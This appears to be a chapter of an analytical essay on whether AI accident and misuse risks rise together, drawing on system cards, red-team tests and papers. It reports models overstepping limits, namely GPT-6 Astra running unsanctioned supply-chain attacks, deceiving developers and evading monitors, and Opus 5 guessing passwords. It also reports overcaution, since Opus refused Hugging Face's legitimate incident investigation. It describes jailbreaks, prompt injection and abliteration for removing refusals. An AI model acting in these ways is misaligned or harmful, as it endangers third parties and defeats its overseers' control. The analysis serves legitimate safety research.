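Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes a real case of $e$ and $h$ moving in opposite directions. (A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a new model.) Some of Anthropic's filters switch a conversation from Opus 5 to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic found that the combination was slightly less aligned on some measures than Opus 5 alone, because the older model behaves a little worse. Anthropic still considers the combination safer, because the older model is less capable.

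### Safety scores and capability in 2024

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested whether more capable models do better on safety benchmarks. It gave each of 26 chat models a capability score based on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. It then correlated the models' capability ranking with their ranking on each safety test, scored so that higher meant safer. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. The paper calls anything below 40% low.

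| Test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| ANLI | Understands text chosen to fool older models | 81.5% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups of people alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists them | −31.4% |
| TAP | Resists jailbreaks written by another model | −42.8% |
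| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP | Lacks knowledge useful for biological, chemical or cyber attacks | −81.1% to −87.5% |

More capable models made fewer factual mistakes, contained more information that would help an attacker, and were no harder to jailbreak. These results fit the researchers' view that capable systems cause fewer random accidents but could do more harm when misused. They count against a simple version of the shared-cause claim, in which every kind of failure gets worse as models improve.

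Sycophancy, however, is an accident risk that rose with capability. The more capable models were more likely to tell honest users what they wanted to hear, a failure that involves no attacker. They also did worse on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games that measures power-seeking and harmful choices, even though they were better at knowing what is right.

The sharpest contrast was in image classifiers. Those that were better at labelling ordinary pictures were also better at labelling naturally difficult photographs, with a correlation of 97.9%, but they tended to be worse at labelling pictures that an attacker had altered pixel by pixel, with a correlation of −41.8%. Ford and colleagues had found that errors on noisy pictures and errors under attack usually go together. Both results can be right, because random noise and an odd photograph are different kinds of unusual input. But higher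 scores on difficult photographs don't show that a classifier has become harder to attack.

These correlations compare models from companies that differ in how much safety training they do as well as in how capable their models are. WMDP also uses questions to test knowledge, which only indirectly measures how much a model would help with an actual attack. Comparing each new model with its predecessor from the same company removes some of the differences between companies.

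### New models against their predecessors

Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 in most of Anthropic's tests of attacks and misuse. It refused 93.75% of malicious computer tasks, up from 81.7%, but both models refused about 89% of malicious coding requests. Anthropic also had an automated attacker attempt prompt injection 200 times in each of 14 computer tasks. With the models' reasoning switched on, 7.14% of the attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8 and 0.54% against Opus 5.

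Opus 5 was also less reckless on its own initiative, but it ignored explicit constraints about as often as Opus 4.8. When Anthropic's staff used it, it sometimes tried to get around filters or network restrictions, and more rarely tried to enter a service illegitimately. Monitoring caught such attempts in fewer than 0.01% of its responses. An early version guessed passwords after it was accidentally logged out of a service.

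Some errors look better or worse depending on how one counts them. Opus 5 was more accurate about facts than Opus 4.8 but also made slightly more false claims. That can happen when a model attempts more questions. If an older model answers 70 of 100 questions and gets 60 right, and a newer one answers 80 and gets 68 right, the newer one gives eight more right answers and two more wrong ones.

The measured improvement against attacks also depends on how success is counted. In a coding test, an automated attacker had 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. The share of attempts that succeeded fell by a factor of more than 12, from 7.03% against Opus 4.8 to 0.56% against Opus 5. The number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded fell by less than half, from 23 to 13. This second figure is the relevant one for an attacker who can keep trying.

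The table compares five recent models with their predecessors. It relies on the developers' own tests except for Opus 4.8, where it relies on *Claude Opus 4.8*, Zvi Mowshowitz's review of the system card.

| New model (compared with) | Resistance to misuse and attacks | Behaviour when nobody asks for harm |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 (Sonnet 4.6) | Better, especially against prompt injection | Better: less risky behaviour of its own |
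| Opus 4.8 (Opus 4.7) | Worse against prompt injection | Better: more honest |
| Opus 5 (Opus 4.8) | Much better against prompt injection | Mostly better |
| Opus 5.5 (Opus 5) | Mixed: fewer refusals of malicious agent tasks | Better: fewer actions that are hard to reverse |
| GPT-6 Astra (GPT-5.6 Sol) | Better against jailbreaks and prompt injection | Better in ordinary coding tasks |

Both columns improved in three of the five cases. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5 was still less aligned than the company's more capable Opus and Mythos models. One would expect the opposite if capability by itself made models misbehave.

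When accident and misuse results improve together, that is only modest evidence that the same flaws cause both. A company that spends more on every kind of safety training will improve both results even if the flaws behind them are unrelated. Companies also choose what to release, and one that found a new model worse in every respect would probably keep training it rather than release it.

The other two cases show that accident risk and misuse risk don't always move together. Mowshowitz attributes Opus 4.8's weakness against prompt injection to the fact that Anthropic removed some training on adversarial situations that it feared would encourage dishonesty. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, as much less likely than other recent models to exceed the limits it has been given. Yet according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for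 Opus 5.5, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the company's agent tests. It also helped most often with legitimate security work. Anthropic ran these tests without the extra safeguards in its products, so they measure the model's own judgement, not what a customer could get it to do. On prompt injection, Opus 5.5 did as well as Opus 5 or better, though Anthropic found it more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

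A test of 1,130 prompt injections from a public competition suggests that who trained a model can matter more than how new it is. Within 15 attempts, the injections succeeded 20.8% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 20.0% against its more capable successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 2.0% against Anthropic's Opus 5. Anthropic ran this comparison and had an interest in its own model doing well, but a tenfold gap is hard to explain by the choice of test. Anthropic's own models also differed widely. When the attacks came through a web browser, 29.7% succeeded against Mythos 5 and 0.93% against Sonnet 5. With Anthropic's strongest product safeguards on, none succeeded against either.

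### A worse rating for a better-behaved model

Besides reporting test scores, Anthropic rates the overall risk that misalignment in its models will lead to catastrophic harm. It rated the risk from Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible" and the risk from Opus 5, in July 2026, "very low". Two months later, it rated the risk from Opus 5.5 one step worse, at "low".

The new rating does not show that Opus 5.5 is more dangerous than Opus 5. It had already appeared in Anthropic's August risk report, before Opus 5.5 was released, and Opus 5.5 had the best score of any model so far on Anthropic's automated test of alignment. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, explains that Anthropic had become less certain of its earlier assessment after companies disclosed that their models had attacked real organisations during hacking tests.

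So the rating rose because the company trusted its evidence less, even though the evidence kept improving. That is a sensible response to surprise, but it means a graph of these ratings would not show how often models misbehave.

Outsiders have reasons to be cautious about the ratings. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a LessWrong post, argues that Anthropic's reassurance about that model sometimes went further than its evidence. The post's concerns include models that recognise tests and AI judges that closely resemble the models they judge. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) checked the August assessment for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review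 but did neither.

### Attacks that nobody requested

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and much harder to jailbreak. OpenAI had both models carry out more than 54,000 simulated coding tasks based on its own staff's work. Astra received 34 serious flags for misaligned behaviour and Sol received 73, or about 6 and 13 in every 10,000 tasks, according to *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a post by the software security company Socket. However, Astra received more flags than Sol for searching for passwords and other credentials.

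Later that month, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from a test on which Astra did worse than its predecessors. AISI gave the models a hacking exercise in a simulated network and watched for *supply-chain attacks*, which were outside the scope of the exercise. In these attacks, an attacker slips harmful code into software that other people install. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed one in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol and none for GPT-5.5. It invented identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

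Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the older models never did. It received an automatic reply with the instruction to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. AISI then rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed local systems were in scope, but Astra still occasionally completed an attack on the simulated internet.

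AISI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking, and OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to stop this behaviour. Astra may also have acted differently because it recognised the simulation. The 29.2% figure is therefore weak evidence of how often a customer's assistant would attack somebody.

Completing an attack also takes both a willingness to try and the skill to succeed, and we can't separate the two from completion rates alone. For example, if Astra and Sol had each tried in 40% of runs, and Astra had succeeded in 73% of its tries and Sol in 16%, the results would have been almost the same as AISI's, but the whole increase would have come from skill. AISI did find that Astra carried out various kinds of unsanctioned attack activity more often than the older models, which suggests that willingness grew as well.

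OpenAI's and AISI's results need not conflict. OpenAI's tasks were ordinary programming and AISI's were hacking, and a model can become more careful in the first while becoming more dangerous in the second. OpenAI's result is more relevant to an accountancy firm, and AISI's to a laboratory that runs hacking tests. AISI's result also matches a real incident in which agents in one of its own tests took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. AISI traced 17 of them to Mythos 5, a strong hacking model, and the other two to GPT-5.6 Sol.

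Catching such behaviour may also be getting harder. OpenAI found Astra less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating plans in its written reasoning, and Astra could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers instructed it to. If monitors miss a larger share of bad actions, flags will fall faster than the actions themselves. OpenAI's evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which testers asked for it, so it doesn't show that Astra hid anything in the 54,000 coding tasks.

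### What a novice can do with a model's help

Refusal rates and attack rates measure how often misuse gets past a safeguard. The resulting harm depends on whether the model's help is useful, which researchers have tested directly in a biology laboratory.

For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use leading language models and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without the safety filters that normally block biological questions. Participants worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on tasks that represented the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the methods or told them which materials to use.

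Four people with AI help (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group, which had no AI help. With only nine successes in total, the trial couldn't rule out a sizeable effect. The confidence interval runs from about a quarter of the internet group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate. Success at growing cells was 68.8% with AI and 55.3% without, which was just short of a statistically significant difference. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from less likely to 2.6 times as likely. The AI group got further through the procedures and was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

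One obstacle was that the models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as their most useful source. As in the espionage campaign, errors that would frustrate an honest user also held back a misuser. Greater reliability helps both kinds of user, which is probably the most important reason that misuse risk can rise while accident risk falls.

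The trial used models from mid-2025. Anthropic now treats Opus 5 as able to significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, though it admits that this is hard to establish with full confidence. It judges that neither Opus 5 nor Opus 5.5 can replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of these kinds. Much of the evidence for these judgements comes from automated tests, and Hong and colleagues found that good scores on such tests had not led to much success in the laboratory.

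The evidence on hacking is stronger because a computer can carry out the whole attack. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that success on easy challenges, in tests on real software and hardware with no planted weaknesses, rose from 14% with Sol to 63% with Astra. AISI built Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberate way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that Sol failed every time, while GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed. The median cost of a successful attack was $429 for GPT-6 Astra and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

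Zero Energy was easier than a real company's network because no security staff were watching, the software lacked recent updates, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards, and it didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker. Even so, the jump in ability between Sol and Astra is large, and a criminal could direct that ability or an agent could use it unasked. In AISI's supply-chain test, the same two models also differed widely in accident risk.

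### Why counting incidents doesn't settle the question

Public lists of incidents include only the events that someone noticed and disclosed. The share of events that get noticed and disclosed can change as fast as the number of events, so yearly counts of real accidents and attacks aren't necessarily a better test than these experiments.

Suppose 1,000 accidents and 1,000 acts of misuse happen in one year, and the public learns of 10% of the accidents and 2% of the misuse. A list of publicly known incidents would then contain 100 accidents and 20 acts of misuse. The next year, accidents fall to 800 and misuse doubles to 2,000. Companies have started searching their records more carefully, so the public learns of 20% of the accidents but still 2% of the misuse. The list for that year contains 160 accidents and 40 acts of misuse. Accidents appear to have risen by 60%, although they fell by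 20%, and they make up 80% of that year's list but 29% of all incidents.

Misuse is probably under-counted because criminals hide it and victims may never learn that AI was involved. Accident counts can also mislead. Between July and September 2026, the public learned of the break-in at Hugging Face, Claude's intrusions into three organisations, and an OpenAI agent that entered the Australian government's Medicare statistics portal and opened non-public files. A yearly count would show these as a sudden rise in accidents. Part of that rise was probably real, since models had become much better at hacking, but part may have come from companies looking harder for accidents and feeling more pressure to disclose them after the first case.

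Growth in use also distorts incident counts. If people run ten times as many tasks and incidents only double, the number of incidents per task has fallen by 80%, but a list of incidents can't show this because it leaves out the tasks that went well. Incidents are also hard to sort by intent, because whoever classifies them has to decide where to put cases like the hidden instruction that made the accountants' assistant delete its own user's files.

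### Which parts of the prediction hold

The prediction about harm has the best support. In hacking, the same gain in ability that helped models get through AISI's hardened network also made unrequested attacks more likely to succeed. The support from biology is weaker, because the one large trial found little benefit to novices and there is no comparable evidence about accidents.

The evidence loosely supports the prediction about flaws. Better behaviour and better resistance to attack arrived together more often than not, but safety spending that improved both could explain this as easily as shared flaws could. Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.5 also show that a single training decision can make the two diverge. Developers therefore can't substitute a low accident rate for testing against attackers.

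Error rates for ordinary work have mostly fallen, so accidents and misuse do not rise together per task. They may still rise together in total, because a cheaper and more useful model attracts more users, both honest and criminal. By OpenAI's figures, Astra would produce more serious flags than Sol if people gave it a little over twice as many tasks as Sol.

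## Which research reduces both risks, and which reduces one at the cost of the other?

If accidents and misuse share some of their causes, some research should reduce both. In a short talk, *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, Ngo (2024) made the stronger claim that people who try hard to prevent misuse will end up doing much of the work needed to prevent misalignment. He reasoned that AI systems are changing from tools into agents, and that misusing an agent means giving it a goal and leaving it to work by itself. From then on, he argued, it behaves much like a misaligned agent.

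The espionage campaign of 2025 and the break-in at Hugging Face fit this description. Spies were using Claude, while OpenAI's agents were acting for no one, yet both used credentials they had found to get further into other people's systems. In the few minutes he had, Ngo also paired several problems from the two sides. The problems in each pair have much in common but differ in some way.

A company can use many of the same tools to catch misbehaving models and misbehaving users, because both jobs require it to record long sessions, flag the suspicious ones and have a person review them. It has to respond to the two problems differently, though. Anthropic could close the spies' accounts, but that doesn't help when a model misbehaves no matter who is using it. Some checks on users, such as who they are and what they asked last week, are also no use for monitoring agents that a company runs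 for itself.

Ngo also compared planted backdoors with *deceptive alignment*, in which a model behaves well until its situation changes and then follows a different policy. In both cases, certain inputs would radically change the model's behaviour, and testers don't know which ones. But an attacker can choose a random string as the trigger, and no realistic test would contain it. A deceptive model has to recognise its opportunity, such as a moment when nobody is checking its work, and testers can at least try to stage one. Checking where training data came from can stop an attacker from planting a backdoor, but it doesn't prevent deceptive alignment if the developer's own scoring rewarded the model for behaving differently when unobserved.

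Another of Ngo's pairs was jailbreaking and *steganography*, which means hiding a message inside an innocent-looking one. He regards both as the problem of an input that leads an AI to do something bad, whether a person or another AI sends it. The attack on Hugging Face gives this view some support, because agents recruited hundreds of others through a message board. But the comparison fails if the receiving model is already prepared to misbehave. Better refusal training makes jailbreaking harder, but two copies of the same misaligned model might both be ready to misbehave, and a hidden message would only have to tell the other copy when. A company could have a separate model reword everything its agents send each other, which might scramble a hidden code but wouldn't stop a plainly worded jailbreak.

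Ngo proposed treating both AI systems that seize power and people who use AI to seize it as *misaligned coalitions*, groups of humans and AIs that try to gain power illegitimately. He said that most of the time nobody needs to know who is in charge inside one. Hugging Face didn't need to know, since it cut off the intruders' access before anyone had identified them. OpenAI did need to know who was responsible, because it could remove its agents' reason for attacking by correcting a test, which wouldn't have worked on a government's spies. Ngo's argument is therefore stronger for research on finding or containing bad behaviour than for research on removing its cause.

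### Methods that help with both

Besides monitoring, five methods plausibly reduce both risks.

| Method | Use against accidents | Use against misuse | A recent result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability evaluation | Measures how much harm a stray agent could do | Measures how much help a criminal could get | GPT-6 Astra got into AISI's hardened network in every run it completed |
| Interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) | Can detect bad training that tests of behaviour miss | Can detect the same fault when an attacker caused it | Wang and colleagues saw the "toxic persona" feature become more active at 5% bad data, before misaligned answers appeared |
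| Robustness | Fewer errors on unusual inputs | Fewer successful attacks | Prompt injections in computer tasks succeeded 7.14% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 0.54% against Opus 5 |
| Narrow permissions | A mistaken agent can't reach what matters | Neither can an agent that an attacker has hijacked | Replit separated development databases from live ones |
| Incident reporting | Developers can look for the same failure in their own systems | Other possible victims can fix the weakness first | OpenAI traced the break-in to its agents four days after Hugging Face disclosed it |

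These methods still need adapting to each risk. An honest customer uses a model roughly as its developer released it, but a criminal with an open-weight model can train it further first. Under the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), assessors judge such a model by what a well-resourced person could get it to do through fine-tuning. It therefore reaches a misuse threshold while less capable at release than a hosted model would be. If the threshold is a score of 80 on a test of biology skills and fine-tuning can add 15 points, an open-weight model reaches it with a score of 65 at release.

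Robustness research can reduce accidents even after it has failed against attackers. Qi and colleagues mention a defence that attackers had got past but that still made image classifiers substantially better at handling ordinary damage to a picture. Ford and colleagues found several broken defences that didn't help with noisy pictures, so a developer would have to test whether a particular defence has this benefit.

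Narrow permissions protect only people who want them. A thief who runs his own agent will give it every permission he has.

An incident report on misuse may teach readers the method. A vendor can fully explain how its agent erased a database without this risk, but until somebody fixes the weakness behind a break-in, a full account shows others how to repeat it. OpenAI told the maker of its compromised server about the vulnerability weeks before publishing its own report.

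### When a more obedient model is a better accomplice

Some safety research makes a model more useful to criminals because it makes the model more useful to everyone. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung turn this into an argument about AGI, which they take to be superior to people at virtually every kind of intellectual work. They think today's models may face a milder version of the same problem. Their argument has four premises:

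1. A misaligned AGI would plausibly seek power, since power helps with almost any goal, and it might be able to take control from humanity.
2. Developers can reduce that danger by aligning the AGI, so that it pursues the goals of the people it serves.
3. Some of those people will have reckless or malicious goals, and an aligned AGI would pursue those too.
4. Nobody could carry out a long plan with an AGI that didn't reliably do what they wanted.

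If all four are true, better alignment lowers the risk of a takeover by AI and raises the risk of catastrophic misuse.

Critics dispute that a misaligned AGI would seek extreme power. They argue that it might do better by working directly on its goal, or that it might run on learned habits that apply only in certain situations. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that an AGI with an open-ended goal, such as maximising pleasure, could always use more resources, and that the habits training selects for their usefulness could include seeking power. They call the argument that such an AGI would seek extreme power credible but not proven.

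They also don't think the trade-off follows from the meaning of "alignment". If an AGI were aligned with the interests of everyone who matters morally, there would be nobody left out for it to wrong. An AGI could also match its owners' present goals without following every later change in them, which would make it less useful for a long plot. So whether there is a trade-off depends on what developers' methods do in practice.

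Developers train models on ratings, from people or from another AI model, to make them helpful, honest and harmless. Training for helpfulness and honesty makes dangerous instructions easier to get and more accurate, and only training for harmlessness counteracts this. *Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback*, which introduced a method that uses another model's ratings, warns that the method makes it easier to train AI that behaves as its creators intend, including harmful systems.

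*Representation engineering* changes a model's internal activity directly. Researchers can use it to make a model more honest or less inclined to seek power, and someone else can use it to do the reverse. Only the developer, or someone who has stolen the parameters, can do this to a hosted model, but anyone can do it to an open-weight model. Research on *corrigibility*, a system's readiness to accept correction, raises a similar difficulty, because a system that lets its developer change its goals may let the next person who controls it change them too.

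Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung make an exception for robustness. Robustness researchers try to keep a system's behaviour stable under odd or hostile inputs, but don't choose what that behaviour should be. Their work may therefore not lead directly to a misuse catastrophe, and could prevent jailbreaks if it succeeded. However, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung caution that nobody could redirect a perfectly robust system whose goals were badly chosen from the start. They also see promise in *AI control*, methods meant to keep people safe even if a model works against them.

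Most developers already try to align their models to refuse harmful requests. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept that an AGI with a firm goal of resisting misuse would usually succeed. But users keep finding jailbreaks, a small amount of further fine-tuning can undo a model's refusals, and a malicious developer can train them away. Customers may also not want an assistant that resists them. And the more firmly an AGI resists a thief who tries to redirect it, the harder it may be for its developer to correct.

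To get some idea of how good the refusals would have to be, suppose a plot needs 20 steps in a row. A model that carries out each step correctly 80% of the time completes the plot in about 1.2% of attempts, while a model that is correct 98% of the time completes it in about 67%. Refusals would have to stop more than 98 of every 100 plotters to bring that back down to 1.2%. The calculation puts the better model at a disadvantage, because it assumes that the worse one never refuses and that nobody repairs a failed step.

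Experience with real models only partly supports the argument. A more honest Claude would have been more useful to the spies who used it in 2025, but in Anthropic's reward-hacking experiment, preventing the cheating made the model safer against both accidents and misuse. Companies also have to make their models follow instructions before they can sell them, so safety researchers add less to misuse risk than a comparison with a wholly unaligned AGI suggests. The trade-off seems real for research that gives people finer control over a model, but doubtful for research that removes a model's bad tendencies.

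Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung expect social measures to cause fewer conflicts of this kind. They think slowing competition, requiring outside assessments before release and clarifying who is liable for harm would plausibly reduce one risk without increasing the other.

### What adversarial training costs

Making a model more robust can also worsen its ordinary performance. In *adversarial training*, developers attack a model during training and reward it for giving the right answer anyway. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues proved that in some settings a classifier can't be both highly accurate and hard to attack.

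A classifier could tell cats from dogs using one strong clue and 900 weak ones. The strong clue is right 95% of the time, and small changes to the picture don't affect it. Each weak clue is a number from a bell curve with standard deviation 1, centred on +0.1 for cats and −0.1 for dogs, so alone it is right only 54% of the time. The average of all 900 has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{900}$, or about 0.033. Its centre is therefore three standard deviations from zero on the correct side, so a classifier that uses the average is right 99.9% of the time.

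An attacker now shifts every weak clue by 0.2 towards the wrong animal. The average ends up three standard deviations on the wrong side, so the classifier is right 0.1% of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong clue is right 95% of the time with or without the attack. Without an attack, though, it is about five percentage points less accurate than the first classifier.

Combining the clues more cleverly doesn't avoid the problem. If the strong clue is right with probability $p$ and a classifier's ordinary error rate is $\delta$, then its accuracy under this attack is at most

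$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

With $p=0.95$ and an error rate of 1%, that is 19%. To be right 99% of the time, a classifier must rely on the weak clues in most cases where the strong clue is misleading. An attacker can then create the same disagreement at will.

Adversarial training can also make a classifier worse at handling natural changes in its inputs. In *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) tested twenty adversarially trained classifiers on five image datasets and found that they relied on backgrounds more than ordinary classifiers did.

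A case with two clues shows why. Suppose the animal's shape and the background both have the value +1 for cats and −1 for dogs in training, and the classifier adds them up with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$. Putting all the weight on the shape gives a cat a score of 1, and so does splitting it equally. If an attacker can move the two values by a total distance of 0.5, he can lower the score by

$$0.5\sqrt{w_1^2+w_2^2},$$

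which is 0.5 when all the weight is on the shape and about 0.35 when the classifier splits it. Adversarial training therefore favours splitting. When a cat later turns up in front of a typical dog background, the classifier that uses only the shape still gives it a score of 1, while the other gives it 0 and can't tell what it is. The effect depends on the kind of attack. If the attacker can change each value separately by up to a fixed amount, splitting the weight gains nothing in this example.

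These results don't carry over directly to language models, because their attackers can rewrite a whole request instead of making small changes to numerical inputs. Opus 4.8, which had less adversarial training, was more honest but easier to attack. Opus 5 mostly improved in both respects, so honesty and resistance to attack don't always conflict in current models.

Safeguards against criminal use sometimes make language models refuse legitimate work, including the investigation of accidents. For example, Hugging Face wanted to use Anthropic's Opus to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's agents. Opus refused because of its cybersecurity safeguards, according to *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026), and Hugging Face used an open-weight model instead.

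### Publishing methods and releasing weights

Hugging Face had an alternative because some developers publish their models' parameters. Much accident research also depends on published parameters. For example, outsiders have used Olmo, GPT-OSS and Llama models to try to reproduce Anthropic's reward-hacking experiment.

Publishing safety research can also help attackers. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found that refusals in 13 open-weight chat models depended on one pattern of internal activity. Adding the pattern made a model refuse harmless requests, and removing it stopped the model from refusing harmful ones. Anyone who relies on refusals needs to know that they can be disabled this way, but attackers can use the same finding to disable them.

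CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reports that *abliteration*, which edits a model's parameters to cancel the patterns behind its refusals, is now free and takes minutes for a small model. Tech Against Terrorism, a British nonprofit, gave more than 130 models hundreds of requests a terrorist might make. Open-weight and closed models got similar safety scores, so the open-weight developers had not been noticeably less careful. But abliteration lowered the score of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B from 97 out of 100 to about 3. The test measured whether a model provides what someone asks for, not whether that person could act on it. Apart from one extremist chatbot, the nonprofit found no evidence that terrorists were using the models.

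Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suggest that technical papers on alignment should include a short assessment of how malicious people could use the method. Researchers could then delay publishing a detail or leave it out, though that would make their work harder to check.

*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, 2026), published by Harvard's Belfer Center in October 2026, gives a more worrying account of open weights. It examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a cyber, biological or chemical attack, and ends with nine falsifiable predictions. In the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, the computer scientist Stephen Casper defines a major attack as one that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. He expects the first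 to involve either an open-weight model or a closed model with poor safeguards.

The developer of a closed model can combine refusal training, filters and checks on users. *Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026) points out that the developer can also restrict or withdraw the model later. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards for a few thousand dollars at most, or find a copy with them already removed. Casper estimated that open-weight models were about six months behind closed ones, and thought an open-weight model might match the hacking ability of Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol by around Christmas 2026.

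Casper also describes a conflict between usefulness and safety that applies to closed models too. A model that can help with legitimate virology can probably help someone create a harmful pathogen, so a developer can't maximize usefulness and minimize risk at the same time. Casper would filter much of the hazardous biology out of the training data. This would protect the public even if someone removed the model's refusals, at least until that person trained it on the missing material, but it would also make the model less useful to legitimate virologists.

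Casper calls the best safeguards on closed models "quite good", but the chatbots most people use have not always met that standard. The US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, tested spring 2026 versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. All four refused at first, but after investigators used known jailbreak techniques, each produced a plan for a bombing or an attack on the power grid in under 12 hours, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock*. Juelich's *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (2026) draws on interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, who said the group had used major AI systems to make bombs more lethal and to study failed attacks. Neither case contradicts the Belfer paper, which Juelich co-wrote and which also blames badly protected closed models. But both are reasons not to assume that a model is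 safe because it is closed.

Ngo's case for open release concerns attacks by states. He argues that military programmes have probably built most of the worst biological weapons, and that a state will have advanced AI whether or not anyone publishes the weights. Publishing them would then add little to a state's attack and give everyone else a tool for defence. His argument doesn't work for a terrorist group that could never have trained such a model itself. Closed release has drawbacks too, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) mentions damage to open science and the concentration of power in a few hands.

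Open release is also supposed to let more people find a model's faults and help with defence. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) argues that this isn't enough, because open-weight models have weaker protection, favour attackers and can't be recalled. If an outside researcher finds a vulnerability in such a model, the developer can't fix it in copies that people have already downloaded.

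These questions are easier to decide for one model at a time. Outsiders have learned a lot about reward hacking from Olmo and Llama, and withdrawing those models would do little to protect a hospital from hackers. Publishing the weights of a model that can break into a well-defended network is riskier, because one person who strips its safeguards can do far more harm. The developer can still give selected researchers supervised access to such a model without publishing the weights. But the developer then chooses who sees the model and may control what they publish, as Anthropic did with METR's report on its pace.

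### Fear of misuse as a reason to race

In 2023 Simeon Campos, founder of the French nonprofit SaferAI, described how concern about misuse could make accidents more likely. In his example, a company that fears misuse above all and believes itself more trustworthy than its rivals would want to build AGI before someone with worse intentions did. It would also want a powerful defensive system in place before weaker AI let large numbers of people make biological weapons or launch cyberattacks. Because jailbreaks are hard to prevent, it would want as few public releases as possible along the way. It would therefore have reason to work as fast as it could in private and release only enough to pay for the work.

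Racing to develop AI while keeping the models from the public limits misuse, but it is close to the worst possible plan for preventing accidents. A company in a hurry will choose the quickest repair that seems to work, such as a little more fine-tuning, and won't stop to understand what is happening inside its models. Restricting public access also does nothing about a model that misbehaves inside the company. Campos wasn't recommending the race. He saw a conflict between preventing accidents and preventing misuse over how fast to go, but noted that most other measures, including audits, licences and resistance to jailbreaks, serve both aims.

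One reader replied that the race could be stopped by convincing developers it was suicidal. Paul Christiano disagreed, because he thought much of the danger came from situations in which the chance of catastrophe was nearer 50% than 100%, and reasonable people might put it at 10%. If someone else would probably cause the catastrophe anyway, one company's extra speed adds only part of that risk. A company might conclude that racing raised the chance of catastrophe by 0.03 percentage points for every percentage point it added to its own share of the future. If it trusted itself and feared its rivals, it might well accept 0.3 percentage points of added risk when it expected to raise its share from 20% to 30%.

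Christiano therefore aimed his argument at governments and the public. He wrote that a developer may have a great deal to gain from winning even with a 10% chance of an AI takeover, but that other people shouldn't let it take that risk on its own authority. Persuading a company that racing is against its interests would require showing that the risk is far above 10%, whereas he thought 1% was probably enough to persuade policymakers and the public not to tolerate it. His answer works only if a government can also restrain the company's rivals, because otherwise a company that stops leaves the race to the people whose misuse it feared.

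## Should accident research and misuse research grow together?

Whether or not governments restrain the race, people can try to speed up the research that makes AI safer. Some of that research deals with accidents and some with misuse, and the proposal that the two should grow together could mean any of the following:

- Both should grow as fast as AI capabilities.
- Both should grow in step with each other, so that neither falls far behind.
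- Both should merge into one field, with the same funders, conferences and training.

Someone can hold one of these views without the others. For example, a funder who thinks misuse is by far the larger danger might want safety research to double every year, but give most of the money to misuse research and run it from a separate institute.

### Keeping up with capabilities

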